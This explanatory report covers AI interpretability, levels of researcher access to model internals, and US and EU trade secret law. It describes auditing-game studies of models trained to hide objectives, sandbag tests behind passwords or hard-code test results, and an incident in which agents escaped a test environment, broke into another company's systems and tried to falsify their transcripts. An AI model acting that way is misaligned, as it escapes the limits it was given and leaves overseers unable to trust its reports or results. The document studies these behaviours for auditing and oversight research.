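# Trade secrets and independent research on the internals of AI models

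## What are model internals, and what keeps outside researchers from them?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly calculating which word or part of a word is likely to come next. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers train these models and sell the use of their most capable ones, but do not hand over the models themselves. A customer sends a prompt and gets text back, while the numbers used to calculate that text stay on the developer's servers. Developers guard them because a competitor who had them could run the same product. Outside researchers want to examine some of these numbers to find out why a model behaves as it does and whether the developer's account of it is right. Trade secret law, terms of service and the rules against breaking technical locks all affect whether they may do so.

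### From prompt to next word

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then uses a large table to replace each token with a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block transforms the result for each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the existing list instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

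After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's list of numbers by one more table, the unembedding matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The system then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

A model's weights are the tables of numbers learned in training. Together with the architecture, they determine what the model does, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the lists of numbers that flow between these tables, and they change with every prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces about 13 million numbers in the residual stream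 alone (32 × 4,096 × 100), and a user receives none of them.

Gradients measure how much a model's output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly. Computing them requires working backwards from the output through the weights, an extra step that is not part of producing an answer. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the weights. The model internals are the weights, activations, gradients and architecture, as opposed to the text the model returns.

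### What researchers do with internals

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internals. With the weights, a researcher can run the model at will, switch off a component and observe what changes. Because every block only adds to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues can split a token's logit into contributions from each attention head and feed-forward block, and find which components favoured the token. Gradients measure how sensitive a prediction is to each word of the prompt.

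Activations show what information is present partway through the calculation. In a technique called the logit lens, researchers multiply a middle layer's activations by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped there, to get its provisional prediction. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such predictions contained traces of facts the model had been told not to reveal.

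A simpler tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes at Google DeepMind to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the model and recorded the activations at one layer near the middle. In its plainest form such a probe is a single list of weights *w*, as long as the activation list *x* at each token. The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry, sums the products and averages over the *n* tokens of the prompt:

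score = (1/*n*) × (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

Training adjusts *w* until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. A score above a chosen threshold triggers a safeguard. Probes that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones, so the team designed more complex versions. The best performed about as well as a separate language model checking each prompt. They used less than one ten-thousandth of the compute, because the model being monitored already produces the activations they read. Google has since put such probes into the public versions of Gemini.

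Outside researchers can probe Gemini only indirectly. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Santa Barbara and eBay, tested whether AI agents report truthfully on everyday tasks such as returning a purchase. The researchers had Gemini's transcripts but not its activations, so they replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, a model whose weights anyone can download, and trained probes on that model's activations. The probe for outright false claims scored 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, but it caught only 19% of the false reports when set to raise a false alarm on no more than 1% of neutral turns. The probe is usable as a monitor, but it cannot show what happened inside Gemini when it made a false claim, because the activations come from GLM processing text that Gemini had written.

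It is not yet clear how well a substitute model can stand in for a closed one, and early measurements give reason for caution. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions. For a typical pair, one model's confidence accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. When the researchers deleted sentences from the prompt and measured how the answer shifted, the figure fell to 45%. Models that gave the same answer often relied on different parts of the text.

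### Levels of access

Researchers sort access to a model into three levels, borrowing the terms from software testing. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. Gray-box access adds some internals, such as logits. White-box access gives the researcher weights, activations and gradients in full. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, matched these levels to the methods that each permits:

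| Access | What the researcher gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on other models |
| Gray-box | Some internals, such as logits or token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Weights, activations and gradients | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms, further training of the model, copying of the weights |

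Gray-box access covers a wide range, and its most common form reveals little. Chlenski and colleagues show why with a short derivation. Write *z* for the activations after the last layer and *u* for the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to a given token. The token's logit is the product *z*·*u*, and the logarithm of its probability is *z*·*u* − *C*, where *C* is the same for every token. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes *C*:

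log P(yes) − log P(no) = *z*·(*u*_yes − *u*_no)

These two log-probabilities give a researcher an exact measurement of the model's internal state along one direction. A model of Gaperon's width has 4,096 independent directions in its last layer alone, and the researcher cannot see the earlier layers.

Casper and colleagues add a category, de facto white-box access, that matters for many proposed remedies. A researcher with this access can run any procedure on the model, including every white-box method in the table, except copying its parameters. Casper and colleagues also distinguish "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, training data and source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), however, counts training data as part of white-box access.

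Developers have a real reason to be reluctant to grant access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, leaving resources aside. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) also warns that broad access to some systems may conflict with keeping them secure.

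### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, while anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, asked which scientific conclusions each kind can support. For research into internal mechanisms, they answer "no" for closed models and "sometimes" for open-weight ones, because some questions also require the training data or training code. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also states that some interpretability research needs the model's parameters, which a developer's programming interface (API) does not supply.

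Closed models are hard to study even for researchers who look only at behaviour. A commercial chatbot usually combines a language model with other parts, which may include hidden instructions, filters, web search and further models, and an outsider cannot tell which part produced a given answer. The product also changes over time, whereas a downloaded model file does not. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models can recognise prime numbers, in which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% between their March and June 2023 releases. Both GPT-3.5 versions are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

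Not every researcher can afford to run a large model, even when its weights are open. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight high-end Nvidia processors, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. Researchers can rent such machines instead, and smaller models need far less. A grant can cover these costs, but it cannot buy the weights of a closed model.

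### The physical barrier and the legal ones

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so researchers see only what the developer's interface returns. Chlenski and colleagues, who work at Meta, could include GPT-4o in their comparison because OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. They had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models' interfaces return none, although no law prohibited the measurement. As a result, developers study the internals of their own models, while academics study small open models and hope that the findings carry over.

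Three bodies of law add to this physical barrier. Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It forbids people to acquire, use or disclose such information in certain wrongful ways. Model internals may or may not qualify for this protection. Contract law binds users to the terms of service they accept, which can restrict what they do with a model and its outputs. Anti-circumvention law forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work.

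The physical and legal barriers reinforce each other. A developer that keeps its weights on guarded servers is also taking the kind of precaution that trade secret protection requires. Other laws can restrict what even a willing developer shares. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law may limit access to some datasets, and that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

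Researchers therefore need permission to study what they can already reach and, separately, access to what they cannot. Someone who tests a public chatbot for ways around its safeguards already has the access they need, but worries about a suspended account or a lawsuit. Someone who wants to train a probe on Claude's activations needs access to those activations, which a written promise from Anthropic never to sue would not provide.

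Most remedies provide either permission or access. A safe harbor provides permission through a promise or law that shields good-faith researchers from lawsuits, prosecution or account suspension if they follow set rules. Structured access lets researchers use a model through an interface or procedure without receiving its weights. Some projects need both permission and access, for example when a developer lets a researcher examine a model but reserves the right to decide what the researcher may publish.

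### Who counts as independent

An independent researcher here means someone whom the developer does not employ or pay, and whose questions and publications it does not control. Researchers outside the company can meet the financial condition but not the one about control, or the reverse.

Contracted evaluators are firms or non-profit organisations that test a model by agreement with its developer. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed the field as of December 2025, found that these evaluators usually worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. To make paid auditors trustworthy, Brundage and colleagues propose that individual auditors hold no direct financial stake in the company, that audit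 firms not rely on any one client for a material share of revenue (in financial auditing, the limit is often 10% or 15% of annual fees), and that payment never depend on the result. They concede that an auditor may still skew a finding in the hope of being hired again, and they call for research into payment models that remove the direct dependence. Under the stricter definition above, an evaluator paid by the developer is not independent.

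Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are publicly funded. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. In a few cases they have seen material unavailable to the public, including internal documents and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But developers took part voluntarily, so they have a say in what the institutes can examine. The institutes also answer to their governments, whose priorities may differ from scientific ones.

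University researchers are the clearest case of independence because they usually choose their own questions and publish what they find. They mostly have the same access as any paying customer. Brundage and colleagues describe gray-box and white-box access as highly limited even for professional evaluators. An academic who gets such access by signing an agreement that lets the developer veto publication is no longer independent by the definition used here.

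## What can researchers learn from internals that outputs do not show?

The case for giving independent researchers access to internals depends on internals revealing useful things that outputs do not. In one sense internals must contain more information, because a model calculates every word it writes from its activations, but existing tools may not be able to extract it. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether they can in experiments called auditing games. The organisers train a model to have a hidden flaw, and an auditor who does not know what it is tries to find it. Because the organisers know the flaw, they can count how often each tool leads an auditor to it.

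### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early and influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please its reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training began with invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor who notices the chocolate must still work out that the model is trying to please its reward model.

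*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different kinds of access played the game and three found the objective. Later work suggests that access to internals explains only part of this success. Trenton Bricken and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents as auditors and gave them a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a list of activations into a small number of recurring features that people can label. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded when the tool's training had included the invented documents and failed when it had not. The agents may have used the tool mainly to search the training data. A researcher who received only weights and activations could not count on the same success.

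Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then built a tool that depends less on training data. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, *V*, turns a list of activations *h* into a short text. The second, *R*, receives only that text and tries to rebuild the list. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error:

error = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

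If the text omits most of what the activations encode, the second copy cannot rebuild them accurately, and the error stays high. In the finished tools, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The formula does not require the text to be true or even readable, so the researchers first train both copies on ordinary summaries and check the tool's findings by other methods.

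Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that AI agents using the tool to audit the reward-pleasing model, without access to its training data, found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Activations can therefore reveal a motive that conversation rarely brings out, although agents with the tool still failed in most attempts. The tool also did not help them find noticeably more of the odd behaviours. The researchers scored the attempts after changing the earlier experiment's marking rules, which they thought gave too little credit to evidence from internals.

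### AuditBench

A tool can do well on one planted flaw and badly on another, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models. They trained each one from a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

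Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. To plant a behaviour, the researchers trained the model either on chat transcripts that demonstrate it or on 40,000 documents that describe it. To teach concealment, they used examples of discreet answers, either alone or together with confessions marked as wrong. The behaviour was harder to uncover in models trained with the marked confessions.

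The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent tried each of 13 set-ups 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

The black-box tools change how the agent prompts the target:

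- Prefilling supplies the opening words of the model's answer, which the model then continues.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message, where its training to conceal may not apply.
- Text completion drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text.

The researchers also built "scaffolded" versions of all three, in which a second language model writes many varied prompts, runs them and returns the results to the agent. Another black-box tool supplied reports from Petri, an automated auditing program.

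The five white-box tools work on activations. Two use steering, adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confession. The others are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations).

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0%, scaffolded user sampling to 53.2% and scaffolded prefilling to 51.6%. These were the three best tools, ahead of every white-box one. Without the second language model, the same techniques did no better than chat. The white-box results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target:

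| Planting method | Concealment training | White-box tools, on average | Scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discreet answers only | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents | Discreet answers and marked confessions | 3.5 points below chat alone | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Discreet answers only | Within one point of chat alone | Modest gain over chat |
| Transcripts | Discreet answers and marked confessions | 3.8 points below chat alone | At most 2.1 points above chat |

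White-box tools clearly helped with only one group of models, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools, white-box and otherwise, than with chat alone. Nobody knows which group most resembles a model that acquires a flaw by accident, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn against trusting a tool that has been shown to work on only one kind of target.

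The averages also hide large differences between behaviours. One group of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version that was easiest to audit, chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, a sparse autoencoder in 8, an activation oracle in 14, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools in 15 each. No white-box tool helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, but scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

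Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were a direct clue, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The scores therefore measure how well one fairly small model used the tool, and a skilled person might learn more from the same evidence.

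### Why the black-box tools did well

An earlier experiment with a different design suggests the same conclusion. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of open-weight models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One family gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, and one answered as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to name the secret, with or without the output of a tool.

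When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling and user sampling worked more than 90% of the time on the encoded instruction and on gender. The white-box tools also beat the baseline in those two settings, but by less. Almost nothing worked on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box tools did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the activations during a refusal often contain no trace of it. Prefilling, by contrast, makes the model continue a sentence that calls for the secret.

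The white-box tools did better on ordinary prompts, where the model had to use its secret to answer. As a control, the researchers ran the same tools on the original models, before they were trained on the secret. The advantage mostly vanished, so the signal came from the planted knowledge. Such a test can easily mislead, however. In a draft of the study, the researchers had trained two of the model families only on material related to the secret, which made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data removed the effect.

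Both studies use "black-box" broadly. Cywiński and colleagues apply it to any method that only feeds tokens in and samples tokens out, including non-standard options such as having the model finish a half-written user message. A customer of a closed model may be unable to do this or to switch off the chat format. Someone who has the weights can do both, and can also run every white-box tool. AuditBench's ranking of tools therefore does not show that a researcher is better off with less access.

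### The argument that black-box access is not enough

Casper and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in 2024. At that time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of closed models relied almost entirely on inputs and outputs. They objected that testers can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts. Testing can therefore reveal failures but cannot rule out others. A developer that knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

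Casper and colleagues' main example is a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which this does not happen, while one with white-box access can also train a probe on the model's internals to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If the probe fails, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers, and that failure is stronger evidence than any number of harmless conversations. But a probe can also fail because it is badly designed, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

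The auditing games support the criticism of black-box testing more strongly than they support the hopes for interpretability. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box audits missed a planted narrow loyalty when the auditors did not know whom it favoured, and usually missed it even when they did. But this does not prove that a white-box audit would have found it.

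*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute and partners, compares outputs and internals more directly. Sandbagging is when a model hides how capable it is during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and running probes on activations. It found one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the other three models.

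The probes were the most useful of these methods. They correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered false alarms on honest models, and the team struggled to decide when to believe the probes. In a second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single worked example from the test restored a sandbagger's full performance. Some honest models improved too, so the team still classified only two of five correctly. A developer could use this training to bring out hidden abilities, even though it cannot reliably tell which models were hiding them. Taylor and colleagues caution that a planted password may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises by itself, and that one team and a handful of models cannot establish a detection rate.

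This supports another part of the 2024 argument, that further training can expose dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also argued that gradients produce stronger attacks, and noted that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first computed on an open-weight model, then transferred. The auditing games did not test gradient-based attacks. The larger hope was that understanding a model's mechanism would let an auditor rule out a failure. That has not yet happened, and no auditor in these games could use internals to confidently clear an honest model.

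### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may also make interpretability tools look better than they are. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested three of these tools on behaviour that nobody had planted, and reported a negative result. Three of its four authors had helped to build the natural language autoencoder, so the result does not come from sceptics of the method.

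The researchers first collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find the causes. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misread the code in 1 of 30. Each experiment gave them a claim that a certain edit changes how often a behaviour occurs. They counted the claim as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it moved the rate by 15 or less.

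A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. In some runs it could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after an overnight automated search for better ways to use the tools.

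Karvonen and colleagues think the tools had done better in auditing games because narrow training leaves a concept active that is unrelated to the prompt. An auditor looking for a secret word can list the concepts present just before the model answers and pick out any that are missing from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour, by contrast, is usually in the prompt, along with many things that are not the cause. The tools detected both the cause and the behaviour but rarely linked them. Among claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the causal link was explicit in the autoencoder's text in only 0.6% of cases.

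The study has three limits. The predictor could read activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment itself. All three tools read activations, and a method that traces connections through the weights might do better. The test also covers only behaviours that someone with black-box access can explain by editing a prompt, for one or two dollars each. Internals matter most where no such check exists.

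On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, Anthropic's autoencoder indicated that Claude suspected it was being tested, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations sampled. If that is right, Claude's scores may partly reflect how it behaves when it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cannot check the percentages against a known answer, but they showed that the measured suspicion rose when they steered the model's activations towards it and fell when they steered away. They recommend using the figures to compare one test with another, and warn that the tool sometimes produces false details.

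Developers' own interpretability teams have adjusted their aims accordingly. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how their team at Google DeepMind turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Translating activations into text is proving workable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. However, Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

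The team is nevertheless putting more effort into white-box monitoring, because it expects black-box monitoring to get worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their reasoning, researchers who see only text have less evidence about it.

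### Open-weight models as a substitute

Much of this evidence comes from open-weight models. AuditBench and the sandbagging game used Llama, Cywiński and colleagues used Llama and Gemma, and Karvonen and colleagues tested their tools on Gemma and Qwen. These models let researchers plant a flaw, try every tool, and publish the model so others can repeat the work. Anthropic has released the code for its autoencoder and finished versions for several open models. Open-weight models are a good substitute for closed models when inventing and testing methods, and in one respect they are better, because no developer has to approve the study.

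Open-weight models are less adequate for conclusions about the most capable models. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the gap matters most for abilities that have only just appeared, such as the unwritten reasoning that Lindsey describes. Differences in training matter too. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped with one set of Llama models and hurt with another that had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in training. If a change in training can reverse a result within one model family, a result from Llama is weak evidence about Claude or GPT. Chlenski and colleagues also found that models gave the same answers while relying on different parts of the text, which suggests that findings about one model's internals may not hold for another, even when their outputs match.

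Researchers cannot answer some questions about a particular model by studying a different one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Anthropic's autoencoder suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a language model could plausibly have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. But confirming the guess required the training data, and outsiders had neither the training data nor the activations. Remote access to the model's internals could give them the activations without releasing the weights.

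In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and had succeeded in small ways in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated.

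The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. Henry concedes that existing interpretability tools might not have explained such a long and complicated episode. But nobody could try them on the model behind the attack because it was unavailable, and running them on Llama would not have settled why OpenAI's agents attacked.

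## Are model internals trade secrets, and when is studying them unlawful?

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers doesn't need the law to block outsiders' access to the internals. Trade secret law matters when a researcher learns something about them anyway, whether from a download, an interface, a confidential arrangement or a leak. A developer that sues must show that the information is a trade secret and that the researcher acquired, used or disclosed it in a way the law forbids. American and European law broadly agree on both requirements, but courts have barely begun to apply them to AI models.

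### What makes information a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue in federal court. Its definitions, in section 1839 of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021), cover business, scientific and technical information in almost any form. Such information is a trade secret if it meets these conditions:

- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- People who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means.
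- It has independent economic value because of that secrecy.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), known as the Trade Secrets Directive, sets minimum rules for member states' laws. It similarly defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and is protected by reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information counts as secret if people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, either as a whole or in its precise arrangement. A new combination of well-known parts can therefore qualify.

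In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, held in *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* that a company suing under the federal Act must prove that its information was not "readily ascertainable". In 2018 three senior engineers had left Comet, which makes components used in chip manufacturing, for its rival XP. They took thousands of confidential documents and delivered complete designs for new XP products in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million. The appeals court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the information was readily ascertainable. It ordered a new trial on the three secrets the jury had found XP to have misappropriated.

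On this point, the jury had to decide what XP or others could have worked out lawfully, for example by opening up competitors' products and reading public patents, regardless of what XP actually did. "Readily" meant without significant difficulty, effort or expense. One of the three judges dissented, but only because he thought the evidence against XP was so strong that the mistake made no difference.

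A developer that sues an outsider under the federal Act in California must therefore prove that others could not easily have discovered its secret. It can avoid some of that burden by also suing under California law, where the defendant must prove that the information was readily ascertainable and must actually have obtained it lawfully. Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?*, a law firm's commentary, suggests that *Comet* may change how companies choose between federal and California law. The Ninth Circuit's decision may not stand, since Comet asked the Supreme Court in September 2026 for more time to challenge it.

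### Weights, activations, architecture and findings

The weights of a closed model are the strongest candidate for protection because developers guard them, competitors could profit from them, and customers cannot simply read them off the model's answers. Neither definition requires the developer to understand what the numbers mean. Even so, *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a law scholar's post on Written Description, answers only "potentially" to the question of whether weights can be trade secrets. The published weights of an open-weight model do not qualify because anyone can download them. Weights that a developer shares only with researchers who promise confidentiality may still qualify.

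Activations are a harder case. The American definition covers information regardless of whether or how anyone stores it, so activations are not excluded just because they exist briefly, during a single calculation. Economic value is a bigger obstacle. A competitor would gain little from the activations for one short prompt, and the Ninth Circuit stressed in *Comet* that information can be secret without being useful. A large collection could be worth more, because a competitor might use it to train a similar model or work out parts of the original.

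European law may also protect activations indirectly. Article 4 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive forbids unauthorised copying of files from which someone could deduce a trade secret. A researcher who copied stored activations without permission could break that rule if the activations revealed something secret about the weights or architecture, even if they had no commercial value of their own.

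The transformer design is public, but developers may not publish the number of layers, the width of each layer or the way the parts fit together. The European definition of a trade secret expressly covers such arrangements. Under *Comet*, however, a developer suing under federal law would have to show that experts could not readily infer these details by proper means. In that case, which concerned hardware, XP's expert testified that anyone could measure the dimensions of a product on sale. Comet replied that reverse engineering could not reveal other vital details, such as material properties, and its own expert called its confidential test data the key to choosing the right components. An AI developer might likewise lose protection for a model's dimensions but keep it for the experiments that led to them.

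Whether a research finding about a model's mechanism is the developer's trade secret depends partly on whether the developer already knew it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe and discovers that a model internally represents whether it is being tested. If the developer never knew this, it will struggle to claim the finding as its secret, although it can argue that the fact was always contained in its secret weights. The claim is stronger if its staff had already made the discovery and kept it confidential.

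How much a publication reveals also depends on its form. A competitor can copy almost nothing from the sentence "this model can tell when it is being tested." Publishing the probe behind that finding reveals more, because the number of weights in the probe shows the width of the layer it reads.

Keeping an unflattering finding secret may be valuable to a developer only because it protects the company's reputation. The American test depends on the value that other people could obtain from the information, so embarrassment alone is a weak basis for a claim. The introductory notes to the European Union's Directive are broader, treating information as commercially valuable if its unlawful disclosure would harm the holder's business or financial interests. A European developer can therefore more easily argue that a damaging finding qualifies.

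### From secret to misappropriation

Studying a trade secret is not in itself unlawful. Under the American Act, a court works through the following steps to decide whether a researcher has misappropriated one:

1. It identifies the secret and confirms that it belongs to someone else.
2. It establishes whether the researcher acquired, used or disclosed that secret.
3. It looks for something wrongful in how the researcher did so, such as improper means of acquisition or disclosure in breach of a duty of confidence.
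4. It asks whether the researcher knew, or had reason to know, of the wrong.

The U.S. Code defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty to maintain secrecy or persuading someone else to breach one. A researcher who obtained a secret with permission can still misappropriate it by publishing it without consent, if they had a duty to keep it confidential or to limit its use.

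The European rules are similar but depend less on what a person knew. Someone who takes a secret through unauthorised access or copying acts unlawfully even without knowing that it was a trade secret. People who later receive the secret, by contrast, are liable if they knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully.

The lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against OpenAI shows how much an American plaintiff must establish about the defendant's own conduct. xAI accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin first dismissed the case in February 2026. She found that xAI had pointed to eight departing employees but to no misconduct by OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code (2)* (2026).

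xAI revised its complaint and lost again on June 15. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), Lin held that asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. The judge refused to let xAI amend the complaint again, because, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported, another attempt would be futile.

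By the same reasoning, a university laboratory should not be liable merely for hiring a former OpenAI engineer. Its position would be much weaker if it asked the engineer to bring files or reveal confidential details.

The case ended before the court had to decide how xAI could prove that OpenAI had used anything stolen. In *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden predicts that this question will be among the hardest in future cases. Developers that sue each other may therefore need the kind of access to a rival's model that they deny to researchers.

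### Reverse engineering and broken terms

Both legal systems allow people to learn a secret by studying a product. The American Act expressly excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Gershenson and Pope, 2026) mentions a YouTuber who spent a year analysing Coca-Cola with borrowed laboratory equipment and produced a recipe described as chemically identical. A person who lawfully discovers a secret this way and has no duty to keep it confidential can also publish it.

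AI developers usually use contracts to try to stop people from studying their models' internals, and European law gives these contracts considerable force. Article 3 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive allows people to observe, study, take apart or test a product that is available to the public. They may do the same with a product lawfully in their possession if they have no valid duty to limit what they learn from it.

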